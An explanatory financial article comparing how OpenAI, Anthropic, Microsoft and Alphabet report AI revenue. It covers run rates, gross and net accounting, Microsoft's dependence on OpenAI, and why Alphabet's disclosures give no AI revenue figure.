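# AI revenue of Google, Microsoft, xAI and other developers compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

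## What counts as AI revenue, and how much do OpenAI and Anthropic earn?

AI revenue is the money companies earn from subscriptions to chatbots and coding tools, paid use of the models behind them, and the computing power that runs those models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, sell little else, so their sales are a fair measure of what customers will pay for AI models. Their rivals' AI revenue is harder to determine because Google and Microsoft sell AI within far larger businesses, the developer xAI belongs to the rocket company SpaceX, and the French developer Mistral publishes a revenue figure only occasionally.

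These companies' revenue figures differ in the period they cover, the kinds of sales they include and, less visibly, how much of each sale the company counts. News stories often compare the figures as if they were equivalent.

Recorded revenue is the sales a company books for a finished period under accounting rules, which in the United States are the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). For example, a café's recorded revenue for the third quarter is its total sales from July, August and September. Run-rate revenue takes recent sales, often one month's, and scales them up to a year. A café that took $10,000 in September has a run rate of $120,000 based on that month, even if it opened in August and has earned far less than that so far. No accounting rule sets how companies must calculate run rate. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating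 after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that the starting period may be a quarter, a month or even a single day.

AI revenue also needs to be separated by kind of sale. Model revenue is the money customers pay to use an AI model, by subscription or by amount of use, such as a student's monthly payment for ChatGPT. Hosting revenue is the money cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon earn by renting out computing to train or run AI models, including models that other firms own. For example, a start-up that rents Amazon's machines to run its own chatbot adds to Amazon's hosting revenue. Bundled revenue is the price of a product that includes AI among other things. If a family buys a photo-storage plan that includes a chatbot, there is no obvious way to say how much of the price is for the chatbot.

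One payment can count as both model revenue and hosting revenue. When a customer pays Anthropic for Claude and Anthropic spends part of the money on computing from Google, Anthropic has model revenue and Google has hosting revenue. Anyone who adds the two companies' AI sales together counts that part twice. OpenAI and Anthropic earn mostly model revenue. OpenAI also sells advertising, which a spokesperson described to Forlini as "scaling rapidly".

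### The latest figures

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to publish its accounts in a registration document filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, before it could sell shares to the American public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and had amended it three times by November 17. Anthropic (2026) announced that the share sale closed on November 20.

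The first amendment, dated November 2, added third-quarter results. Anthropic recorded revenue of $16.956 billion for July to September, up from $11.555 billion in the previous quarter and $1.382 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, put the rise at about 47% in the third quarter, after about 144% in the second. This was partly because price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. The increase also shrank in dollars, from about $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, had noticed the smaller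 dollar increase a week earlier from the original filing, where Anthropic gave third-quarter revenue only as a multiple, 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024.

Anthropic had left its October run rate blank on November 2. By November 10 it had filled in a figure of about $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, called the one-month rise startling and pointed to Anthropic's warning in the same filing that growth may slow sharply.

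OpenAI is still private and publishes no full accounts. It recorded about $10 billion in revenue for July to September, according to an unnamed person cited in The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Bloomberg also cited an unnamed person for the same figure, in a report The Straits Times ran as *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Revenue was nearly 50% higher than in the second quarter and nearly three times the figure of a year before. OpenAI gave investors the details on a call on November 10 and declined to comment to Bloomberg. Both stories describe what OpenAI told its investors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent sources would provide.

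The newest figure for either company, dated December 4, is OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion at the end of November, which the Wall Street Journal reported from unnamed sources. Forlini adds that the run rate was roughly the same two months earlier and is about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations, which would put the target a little above $62 billion.

Anthropic's figures are not certain, even though it filed them with a regulator. Its accounts for the quarter are unaudited, as Rijo notes, and its run rate comes from internal data that no outside party has verified. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes the standard notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus. Still, US law makes Anthropic answerable to investors for the figures in that document. OpenAI has made no comparable filing for the $10 billion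 or the $50 billion. It told Forlini on the record that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter, but it gave no starting figure.

### From a quarter's sales to a run rate

Anthropic calculates its run rate by annualizing usage charges from the latest 28 days and subscription charges from one month, then adding the two, according to EconoTimes. Usage charges depend on how much customers use the models. The Decoder, summarizing work by The Information in March 2026, reported that Anthropic multiplies the usage charges by 13 and the subscription charges by 12. Under this method, a developer with $100 million in usage charges over 28 days and $20 million in monthly subscriptions would report a run rate of $1.54 billion ($1.3 billion plus $240 million).

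OpenAI's method is less certain. The Decoder described it as four weeks of revenue times 13. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it slightly differently, as revenue from active subscriptions combined with a yearly projection of usage. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. Either way, the calculation resembles Anthropic's, and the choice of multiplier makes little difference to the result, since 13 four-week periods make 364 days.

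Multiplying quarterly revenue by four gives $68 billion a year for Anthropic (from $17.0 billion) and $40 billion for OpenAI (from $10 billion). Both are well below the companies' run rates of $81 billion and $50 billion, mainly because sales were growing. The quarterly totals reflect the pace of sales around mid-August, while OpenAI's run rate is for September and Anthropic's is for October, after the quarter had closed. The run rate is about 19% higher than the multiplied quarter for Anthropic and 25% higher for OpenAI, but the run rates are a month apart, so these percentages are a poor guide to which company was growing faster.

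Anthropic cautions that its run rate is neither GAAP revenue nor a forecast. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists a run rate of $9 billion at the end of 2025 among the company's disclosures. In the following three months, Anthropic recorded about $4.7 billion in sales, more than half that amount. The run rate was far too low as a guide to 2026 because sales kept climbing steeply, and it will no longer understate future sales in this way when growth stops.

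OpenAI may be at that point. Its recorded revenue may still be rising even with a run rate that stays at $50 billion from September to November. If sales hold at that pace through December, and if OpenAI counts them the same way in both measures, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter. Recorded quarterly revenue would then level off only in early 2027.

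Anthropic has overtaken OpenAI this year. In March, OpenAI had a run rate of around $25 billion and Anthropic had $19 billion, according to The Decoder. Anthropic was at $30 billion in April and has since moved well ahead, though some of its lead comes from accounting differences.

### Gross and net reporting of a $100 sale

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell some of their AI through cloud companies. For example, a business that already buys computing from Amazon can use Claude through Amazon's service and pay Amazon for it. Amazon keeps part of the payment and Anthropic gets the rest. Anthropic must then decide whether to count the customer's whole payment as revenue (gross reporting) or only the part Anthropic keeps (net reporting).

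Suppose a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. The $100 comes from Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, and the $20 is an assumption. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 sales and marketing cost. A company that reported the sale net would record $80 of revenue and no such cost, so both would be left with $80.

How a company reports revenue from a sale depends on whether it is the principal or the agent. A principal reports gross revenue, while an agent reports only its share. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor interviewed by Axios, describes the principal as the party that controls the relationship with the client and is responsible for delivering the product. Anthropic considers itself the principal whenever a customer uses Claude, whichever cloud company sends the bill. OpenAI considers Microsoft the principal when Microsoft sells OpenAI's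 models through its Azure cloud service, and considers net revenue the more accurate figure. McKenna sees nothing improper in this. Two companies with the same business can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts and the case they make to the SEC.

OpenAI does not report everything net. By The Decoder's account, net reporting applies to the Azure sales, where OpenAI receives 20% of the price and counts only that 20%. On its own sales OpenAI counts the full price, although it passes 20% of its revenue on to Microsoft. A $100 sale can therefore enter the accounts in several ways:

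| Sale for $100 | Recorded revenue | Partner's share, recorded as a cost | Left for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, through a cloud company that keeps $20 (gross) | $100 | $20 | $80 |
| The same sale under net reporting | $80 | none | $80 |
| OpenAI model that Microsoft sells through Azure (net) | $20 | none | $20 |
| OpenAI's own sale, with 20% going to Microsoft | $100 | $20 | $80 |

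The choice between gross and net reporting affects revenue but not profit. Anthropic had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Under net reporting, its revenue and expenses would fall by the same amount, so the loss would still be $567 million. Ratios that investors use would change, such as profit as a share of revenue or the company's value as a multiple of revenue.

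Net reporting seems to have only a modest effect on the comparison with OpenAI. Before the prospectus became public, one unnamed source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that it would lower the company's revenue by about 6% to 10%. The same percentages would reduce the later third-quarter figure from $17.0 billion to between $15.3 billion and $15.9 billion, and the run rate from $81 billion to between $73 billion and $76 billion. Anthropic's sales for the quarter would still be more than 50% higher than OpenAI's, and its run rate at least 45% higher. The share of Claude sales that pass through cloud companies may have changed since the source gave that estimate.

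Restating OpenAI's sales gross instead could make a bigger difference. OpenAI counts $20 of each $100 that customers spend on its models through Azure, so gross reporting would multiply that part of its revenue by five. The effect on OpenAI's total revenue depends on how much Microsoft sells.

### How OpenAI's $70 billion became $50 billion

Two very different run rates for OpenAI appeared in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, the Axios story *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue, another name for a run rate, was nearing $70 billion. Its unnamed sources said that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. On October 8, the Financial Times reported a much lower figure. A person familiar with the matter then told Reuters that OpenAI had given investors a September figure of almost $50 billion, less than it had signaled before (*OpenAI's September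 annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, Reuters story on KSL). The same day, Mills corrected her earlier number in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

The later figure for OpenAI is $20 billion lower than the one reported ten days earlier. Both describe its sales in about September, so the difference must come from what they count.

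The $10 billion quarterly figure that emerged in November is consistent with a $50 billion run rate measured on the same basis as OpenAI's recorded revenue, but hard to reconcile with a $70 billion one. A run rate of $50 billion implies sales of about $4.2 billion in September, which leaves $5.8 billion for July and August, or $2.9 billion a month. That fits a company that had averaged about $2.2 billion a month in the spring and was growing quickly. A run rate of $70 billion implies $5.8 billion in September, which leaves only $2.1 billion a month for July and August. That is less than the spring average, even though sales were supposedly surging.

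Gross counting is an obvious possible explanation for the missing $20 billion. Counting Azure sales in full, as Anthropic does with its own cloud sales, would raise OpenAI's total without any new business. It is uncertain how much of the gap this explains. If the 20% share that The Decoder described in March still applied in September, OpenAI counts $20 of every $100 in Azure sales, and gross counting would add the other $80. To explain the whole gap, customers would have needed to buy OpenAI's models through Azure at a pace of roughly $25 billion a year.

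## How much AI revenue does Microsoft have, and how much of it comes from OpenAI?

Microsoft's latest published figure for AI revenue, from April 2026, is an annual run rate of more than $37 billion. OpenAI probably accounts for well over half of that, though this is an estimate because Microsoft hasn't published a breakdown. Microsoft sells computing to OpenAI, takes a share of OpenAI's sales, and sells OpenAI's models to its own Azure customers. It also owns about a quarter of OpenAI.

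### The $37 billion run rate

Microsoft (2026) said on its April 29, 2026, earnings call that its AI business had passed a run rate of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. That growth implies a run rate of about $16.6 billion a year earlier. Microsoft had reported more than $13 billion in January 2025, so the run rate rose by roughly $4 billion over the next quarter and by about $20 billion over the year after that.

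In their prepared remarks, chief executive Satya Nadella and chief financial officer Amy Hood did not say which products count as part of the AI business, or whether its annualized revenue is a quarter's sales multiplied by four or a month's multiplied by twelve. If it is based on a quarter's sales, AI sales for January to March were about $9.3 billion, or 11% of Microsoft's $82.9 billion in revenue. Outside estimates assume that the total includes payments from OpenAI. This is reasonable, since OpenAI buys computing to train and run AI models, but the executives did not say so explicitly.

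Microsoft does not seem to have updated the figure since. Microsoft (2026) gave new numbers for Azure and its Copilot assistants in the prepared remarks for its July 29 call, but no new AI run rate. The business highlights in its *FY27 Q1* results announcement, published on October 28, do not include one either. The $37 billion figure is therefore two quarters older than Microsoft's latest results, which is a long time for a business that had more than doubled in a year.

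### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

Microsoft discloses its revenue from OpenAI because its large stake makes OpenAI a related party under accounting rules. According to Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the SEC, this revenue was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year that ended on June 30, 2026. That was about 7% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion.

Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reported from Microsoft's quarterly filing that OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the next quarter, July to September. That was about 11% of the company's total, and up from an average of about $6 billion a quarter in the previous fiscal year. Microsoft now gets more quarterly revenue from OpenAI than from any one of three other businesses: Xbox, search and advertising, and Windows licensing plus Surface devices.

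OpenAI pays Microsoft mainly for computing on Azure and through a share of its own sales. Microsoft reports one figure that includes both and does not separate them.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI for July to September can be split roughly into a revenue share and payments for computing and any other services. OpenAI recorded about $10 billion in revenue that quarter, and in March it was paying Microsoft 20% of its sales. At that rate, the revenue share would be at most about $2 billion, leaving $8 billion or more for computing and other services. The actual split may differ because the companies revised their agreement in April 2026, which may have changed the terms of the revenue share.

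Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue rises only when customers buy more from OpenAI. OpenAI's spending on computing also rises when it trains a larger model, which may happen long before anyone pays to use that model.

OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion when the fiscal year ended on June 30, as much as it had bought in an average quarter that year. Companies record revenue when they deliver a service, which can be before the customer pays. Microsoft's contracts generally require payment within 30 to 60 days.

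The $24.1 billion should not include sales of OpenAI's models to Azure customers. Those customers pay Microsoft, so the sales count as Microsoft AI revenue but not as revenue from OpenAI.

### Testing the 70% estimate

In August 2026, soon after the annual report came out, several outlets reported that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, attributed the figure to recent analysis of Microsoft's filings. The financial news service Newsquawk reported the same share alongside the $24.1 billion in *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. That headline overstates what Microsoft disclosed, because the company published the $24.1 billion but not its total AI sales for the same year.

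If $24.1 billion is 70% of the total, the total is about $34 billion. The $24.1 billion is a full year's recorded revenue, while the $37 billion run rate is the pace of sales in early 2026, when the AI business was larger than it had been for most of the year the $24.1 billion covers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 65%, but this mixes two different measures.

A better comparison uses estimated AI sales for the whole fiscal year. Growth of 123% in four quarters is about 22% a quarter. If growth was steady, the annual run rate was about $25 billion in July to September 2025, $30 billion in October to December, $37 billion in January to March 2026 and $45 billion in April to June. Dividing each figure by four and adding the results gives about $34 billion for the year, which would make OpenAI's share 70%.

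| Revenue from OpenAI | Microsoft's AI total | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| $24.1 billion, recorded in the year to June 2026 | $34 billion, estimated sales in the same year | 70% |
| $24.1 billion, recorded in the year to June 2026 | $37 billion, run rate in early 2026 | 65% |
| $24.1 billion, recorded in the year to June 2026 | $45 billion, estimated run rate in April to June 2026 | 53% |
| $40 billion, July to September 2026 multiplied by four | $37 billion, run rate in early 2026 | 108% |

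Only the first row compares figures from the same period. The last row gives OpenAI an impossible share of more than 100% because it compares OpenAI's annualized purchases from July to September with the April run rate for Microsoft's whole AI business. If all of OpenAI's payments count toward that business, its run rate must have been above $40 billion by July to September. If the business had kept growing by 22% a quarter, its run rate would have been about $55 billion and OpenAI's share about 72%.

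The 70% estimate is therefore plausible, but it depends on steady growth and on Microsoft counting every payment from OpenAI as AI revenue. If Microsoft excludes OpenAI's revenue-share payments from its AI total, OpenAI accounts for less of that total.

Hood said in July that nearly 90% of the year's cloud revenue came from customers outside "frontier model companies", meaning the developers of the most advanced models. Her figure is compatible with the 70% because it is a share of a much larger total. Microsoft's cloud revenue was $214.4 billion, including office software, business applications and part of LinkedIn, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion was 11% of that.

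The 70% covers only what OpenAI pays Microsoft, not how much Microsoft relies on OpenAI's technology. Some of the remaining 30% also depends on OpenAI, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its own Copilot products. That dependence may be shrinking, as Microsoft now runs some Copilot features on Anthropic's models and on its own MAI models.

### Why the two $10 billion figures cannot be added

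From July to September, OpenAI had about $10 billion in revenue, and Microsoft recorded $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI. Much of the same money appears in both figures, so their $20 billion sum overstates what customers spent on AI.

If customers pay OpenAI $100, and OpenAI then pays Microsoft $20 as its revenue share and $80 for computing, each company records $100 of revenue. Their revenue adds up to $200, although customers spent only $100.

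A sale through Azure causes a smaller overlap. Under the terms reported in March, when a customer pays $100, Microsoft records $100 in revenue and OpenAI records $20, for a combined $120. Measuring customer demand would require adding OpenAI's sales to Microsoft's AI sales to everyone except OpenAI, then subtracting what Microsoft passes on to OpenAI. Microsoft does not publish enough data to do this.

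OpenAI's charges from Microsoft for the quarter were about as large as all its sales, at around $10 billion each, and it also has to pay salaries and buy computing from other companies. Customers' money cannot have covered all of this. OpenAI makes up the difference mainly with money from investors, who buy its shares in the hope of later profits. In the example above, if OpenAI also needs $50 for its staff, it has to get that $50 from an investor, borrow it, or leave a bill unpaid.

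Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI therefore depends on OpenAI's investors as well as its customers. It is real revenue, because Microsoft delivers the computing and has a right to be paid. But if investors became less willing to fund OpenAI's cash burn, that revenue could fall even while demand for ChatGPT held steady.

Most of the $24.1 billion must have come from OpenAI's customers and from investors other than Microsoft. Microsoft's own investment in OpenAI has led to criticism, from Newsquawk for example, that it is paying for its own sales. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid in $11.9 billion of the $13.0 billion it has committed to OpenAI since their partnership began in 2019. Even if OpenAI had saved all of this and spent it on Azure in the last fiscal year, it would have covered less than half of the $24.1 billion.

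### Copilot and other AI sales

If OpenAI's share was about 70% in early 2026, the other 30% of the $37 billion run rate was about $11 billion a year. Several products could be part of that remainder.

The best known is Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for Word, Excel and other office programs. Employers buy it by the seat, meaning one subscription per worker. Microsoft had more than 20 million paid seats in April and more than 30 million in July. It did not give an average price on either call, and large buyers may well get discounts. If seats average $20 to $30 a month, 20 million would bring in $4.8 billion to $7.2 billion a year, and 30 million would bring in $7.2 billion to $10.8 billion.

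The April range would leave roughly $4 billion to $6 billion of the $11 billion for everything else. This includes Foundry, the Azure service through which businesses use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, xAI and others. In July, Microsoft said that Foundry had 100,000 customers and that its revenue had more than doubled in a year, but gave no dollar amount. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had 50 million users, many of whom may pay nothing. Its revenue grew by more than 60% in the quarter when Microsoft began charging by usage. Microsoft gave a dollar figure for only one smaller AI product, LinkedIn's recruiting agents, which had passed a run rate of $450 million by April.

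Gross reporting could fully explain the gap between OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion run rates only if Azure sales of OpenAI's models had reached about $25 billion a year. Microsoft would count all of those sales in its own AI revenue, but its AI sales to customers other than OpenAI, including Copilot, appear to have had an annual run rate of only about $11 billion early in the year. Two more quarters of 22% growth would have raised that to about $17 billion. Gross reporting therefore probably explains only part of the gap, unless sales through Azure grew exceptionally fast over the summer or the 20% share has changed.

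Bundling makes it even harder to tell how much of Microsoft's revenue comes from AI. Its new E7 suite combines Copilot with security tools and software for managing AI agents, and customers bought millions of seats within two months of its launch. Microsoft has to decide how much of each E7 subscription to count as AI revenue, and it has not published a rule for doing so.

The consumer version of Microsoft 365 poses the same problem. Its cloud revenue grew 28% in the last fiscal year, while the number of subscribers grew only 7%. Hood attributed the growth mainly to higher revenue per subscriber, helped by a price increase the year before. The subscription now includes AI features, so Microsoft could defend counting all or none of the extra revenue as AI revenue.

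### What Azure's revenue reveals

In October 2026, Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue for the first time. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reported that it was $33.2 billion for July to September, up 48% from a year earlier. Microsoft had previously given only quarterly growth rates and an annual total, which passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026.

If all of the $10 billion from OpenAI counts as Azure revenue, OpenAI accounted for 30% of it and other customers spent $23.2 billion. If Microsoft records the revenue share elsewhere, OpenAI's percentage is lower, perhaps about a quarter.

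OpenAI was also an important source of Azure's growth. Azure's revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, from about $22.4 billion a year earlier, an increase of about $10.8 billion. OpenAI's payments in the earlier quarter were probably no more than $6 billion, the quarterly average for a fiscal year in which its spending was rising. Its payments have therefore probably grown by at least $4 billion, which would be more than a third of Azure's increase if all of them count as Azure revenue.

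Azure's revenue does not show how much AI Microsoft sells, because Azure also hosts websites, databases and ordinary business software. Microsoft does not say how much of the other $23.2 billion is for AI. Even a single customer's bill can be hard to divide. A retailer that builds a shopping assistant may pay for an AI model, the database that holds its product list and the servers that run its website. The database and servers are not AI products, but the retailer might not be paying for them without the assistant.

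Azure revenue also excludes some of Microsoft's AI sales. In its annual report, Microsoft counts Microsoft 365 Copilot with its office software, while GitHub's cloud services fall under "Azure and other cloud services". Adding Copilot revenue to Azure revenue still wouldn't give an AI total, because Azure revenue includes non-AI services.

Microsoft's new reporting categories could cause similar confusion. In October it reported quarterly revenue of $76.8 billion, 83% of its total, for a division called Agents and Infra. "Agents" usually refers to AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, but the division includes Azure and Microsoft 365 subscriptions, so its revenue, like Azure's, is not a measure of AI sales.

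### Backlog and investment gains

Microsoft's commercial backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has yet to deliver, was $677 billion at the end of September, more than seven times its revenue for the quarter. For example, a three-year Azure contract for $30 million enters the backlog in full when it is signed, but Microsoft records the revenue only as it provides the service. The backlog also covers office software and other products without AI.

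OpenAI accounts for a large part of Microsoft's backlog. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) puts OpenAI's planned further purchases of Azure services at $250 billion, and Hood's July figures imply a similar order of magnitude. The backlog had grown by 84% in a year to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI. The total a year earlier was therefore about $368 billion. Even if none of that had come from OpenAI, 25% growth would have raised it to only about $461 billion, so at least $217 billion of the backlog, or about a third, must have come from OpenAI.

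Much of this money is years away. In July, Microsoft expected to record about 30% of the backlog, or roughly $200 billion, as revenue within 12 months. It could also receive less than the contracted amount, since its annual report lists possible renegotiation of commitments as a factor in estimating the backlog. This risk is greater for a customer that relies on investors to pay its bills.

Gains on Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic are not revenue either. They reflect changes in the recorded value of those investments, and Microsoft reports them under other income. In the last fiscal year it recorded $6.5 billion in net gains on OpenAI before tax, after a loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Most of the gain came from OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025. The reorganization and other funding reduced Microsoft's percentage stake, but the stake's recorded value rose under the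 accounting method Microsoft uses.

These gains can vary widely from quarter to quarter. According to Microsoft, OpenAI reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in July to September 2025, then added $7.6 billion the next quarter. In July to September 2026, the gain was only $0.2 billion, even though revenue from OpenAI reached $10 billion. Microsoft's stake in Anthropic produced a separate gain of $3.2 billion in April to June 2026, which likewise did not come from selling AI.

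## What do Alphabet's reports reveal about Google's AI revenue?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, does not seem to have published a dollar figure for its AI revenue. It reports revenue for Google Cloud, subscriptions and search advertising, but each combines AI with older products. Google Cloud's annualized AI revenue was probably between $31 billion and $65 billion in July to September 2026. This rough estimate depends on several assumptions and includes whatever Anthropic pays Google for computing.

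### Google Cloud's $30.7 billion quarter

Google Cloud's revenue for July to September was $30.71 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That was 24% of Alphabet's total revenue. The division's operating profit roughly tripled, from $3.59 billion to $11.12 billion, which was 36.2% of its revenue.

Much of what Google Cloud sells is not AI. Its largest part, Google Cloud Platform, rents out computing, storage and databases, and sells access to AI models. The division also includes Workspace, Google's office suite, and the security company Wiz, which Google finished buying in March 2026. On the October earnings call, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI infrastructure and AI products were the main driver of the division's growth, according to a Chinese translation, 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026).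 He gave no amount for either.

Google has also begun to sell its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs), as complete systems that customers install in their own data centers. Haranas (2026) reported in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that these sales were "a meaningful contributor" to the quarter's growth. A customer that rents TPUs pays for as long as it uses them, while one that buys a system may not buy another for years. Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four could therefore overstate annual revenue if the quarter included unusually large deliveries.

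Google Cloud's backlog was $561 billion at the end of September, up from the $155 billion reported a year earlier in Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*. Alphabet expects to record just over 55% of it as revenue within 24 months. That is about $310 billion, or $39 billion a quarter, which is more than the division's current quarterly revenue. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) gives a backlog of $567.7 billion for all of Alphabet. That total includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that will offer TPU systems and in which Google holds a minority stake.

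Google Cloud's profit is no better as a measure of AI, because Alphabet records the cost of shared AI research, including work on its Gemini models, outside the division. Those costs rose 71% to $7.7 billion in the quarter, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

### Growth rates, seats and tokens

For AI, Alphabet publishes growth rates and counts of users, seats and tokens (the units of text a model processes and generates). The run rate Pichai gave in October, half a trillion dollars, was for the whole of Alphabet. The figures below come from Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) and *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, and from Rijo's article on the Gemini app.

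| What Alphabet discloses | Latest figure | What a revenue estimate would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Cloud revenue from products built on Google's generative AI models | Nearly 800% in the year to January–March 2026 | The starting amount |
| Paid seats for Gemini Enterprise, an AI service for employers | More than 8 million, in the results for late 2025 | The average price and a current count |
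| Tokens that customers process directly through Google's models | Nearly 32 billion a minute, in October 2026 | The average price per token |
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | More than 1 billion, in October 2026 | The number who pay, and how much |
| Paid consumer subscriptions of all kinds | 350 million, in April 2026 | The number that include AI, and their price |

Growth of nearly 800% means revenue became almost nine times as large. It could have gone from $100 million to nearly $900 million, or from $500 million to nearly $4.5 billion.

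The seat count allows a partial estimate. If each seat costs $20 to $30 a month, the same as for Microsoft's Copilot above, 8 million seats would bring in $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion a year. The business has grown since that count. The number of paid monthly users rose 40% in the first quarter of 2026, and companies that already used Gemini Enterprise in the third quarter of 2025 had more than quadrupled their spending a year later, according to Haranas.

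Token counts track revenue more closely because Google charges for tokens. At 32 billion tokens a minute, customers would process about 16,800 trillion in a year. An average price of $1 per million tokens would bring in about $17 billion a year. Annual revenue would be about $4 billion at 25 cents per million and about $34 billion at $2.

That average is hard to guess because Google's smaller Flash models cost less than its largest ones, output usually costs more than input, and big customers may negotiate discounts. The number of tokens has more than quadrupled in a year, but revenue will have grown more slowly if customers moved to cheaper models or prices fell.

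The Gemini app's billion users are an even weaker guide to sales, since many of them pay nothing. Rijo notes that Alphabet's third-quarter documents give neither the number of paying AI subscribers nor the app's revenue. On October 9, after the quarter ended, Google gave people more reason to pay by removing two of the three models available to free accounts, leaving only the lightest.

### Why 350 million subscriptions give no Gemini revenue

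Alphabet's count of paid subscriptions includes YouTube and Google One, a file storage plan that includes Gemini in some versions. A subscription to ad-free YouTube counts the same as a subscription to Gemini. YouTube's music and premium services alone had more than 150 million subscribers by October, including people on free trials.

If 5% of the 350 million subscriptions were AI plans at $20 a month, they would bring in $4.2 billion a year. If the share were 20%, they would bring in $16.8 billion. The published count is consistent with either figure.

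Revenue gives a somewhat better indication. Alphabet reports consumer subscriptions together with app sales and devices such as Pixel phones, under "subscriptions, platforms and devices". Revenue in this category rose 19% to $12.4 billion in January to March, about $2 billion more than a year earlier. Chief financial officer Anat Ashkenazi credited YouTube subscriptions and Google One, which benefited from demand for AI plans. If no other part of the category shrank, AI plans must have added less than $2 billion a quarter, or $8 billion a year. Total revenue from AI plans could be a little higher, since some people already subscribed a year earlier.

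### Three sales in Alphabet's accounts

The table follows three sales, with assumed prices, to the lines where Alphabet reports them.

| Sale | Reported line | Part that is AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| A $20 monthly plan with Gemini and storage | Subscriptions, platforms and devices | Depends on the value of the storage |
| $1,000 of Gemini use through Google Cloud | Google Cloud | All of it |
| A $2 click on an advertisement beside an AI-written search answer | Google Search and other | No agreed value |

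The $20 plan bundles Gemini with storage. If the same storage costs $10 without Gemini, Google could reasonably count the other $10 as AI revenue. But a customer who subscribes only for Gemini is effectively paying the full $20 for AI.

The company's $1,000 is plainly AI revenue, although Alphabet combines it with Google Cloud's other revenue. This spending may also lead to other sales. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told analysts that customers who build AI agents also buy computing for the agents' tasks, storage for their memories and databases for them to consult. These purchases are as hard to classify as the database and servers behind the retailer's shopping assistant on Azure.

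Advertising revenue is the hardest to classify. Google uses AI to write search answers in AI Overviews, which puts a summary above the usual links, and in AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had joined the two into one search experience. Haynes (2026) describes traditional search as merging with them too in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, so Google has less and less of a separate AI product with its own sales.

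When a shopper asks Google about running shoes, reads an AI-written answer and clicks on a shop's advertisement, the shop might pay Google $2. All $2 could count as AI revenue because the advertisement appeared beside an AI answer. But if the shopper would have clicked on the same advertisement in an ordinary search, AI added no revenue. If ordinary results would have led to two such clicks, the AI answer cost Google $2. Nobody can observe what the shopper would have done without the AI answer, and no accounting rule requires Alphabet to estimate it.

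Recent results suggest that AI brings Google more searches but, for now, less money from some of them. The number of searches grew faster in July to September than at any time in the past five years. Yet growth in search revenue slowed to 12%, from 17% in the second quarter and 19% in the first, according to *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). According to 网易, Alphabet's executives acknowledged that one reason was the rapid growth of AI Mode searches, which currently earn less. They also pointed to exchange rates and advertising spending in some industries.

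The slowdown came from weaker growth in paid clicks. Rijo found in Alphabet's quarterly filing that paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% for the first nine months of the year, while the average price per click rose 4% in both periods. The click count also includes advertisements in Gmail, Maps and Google's app store, so AI answers cannot explain all of the change.

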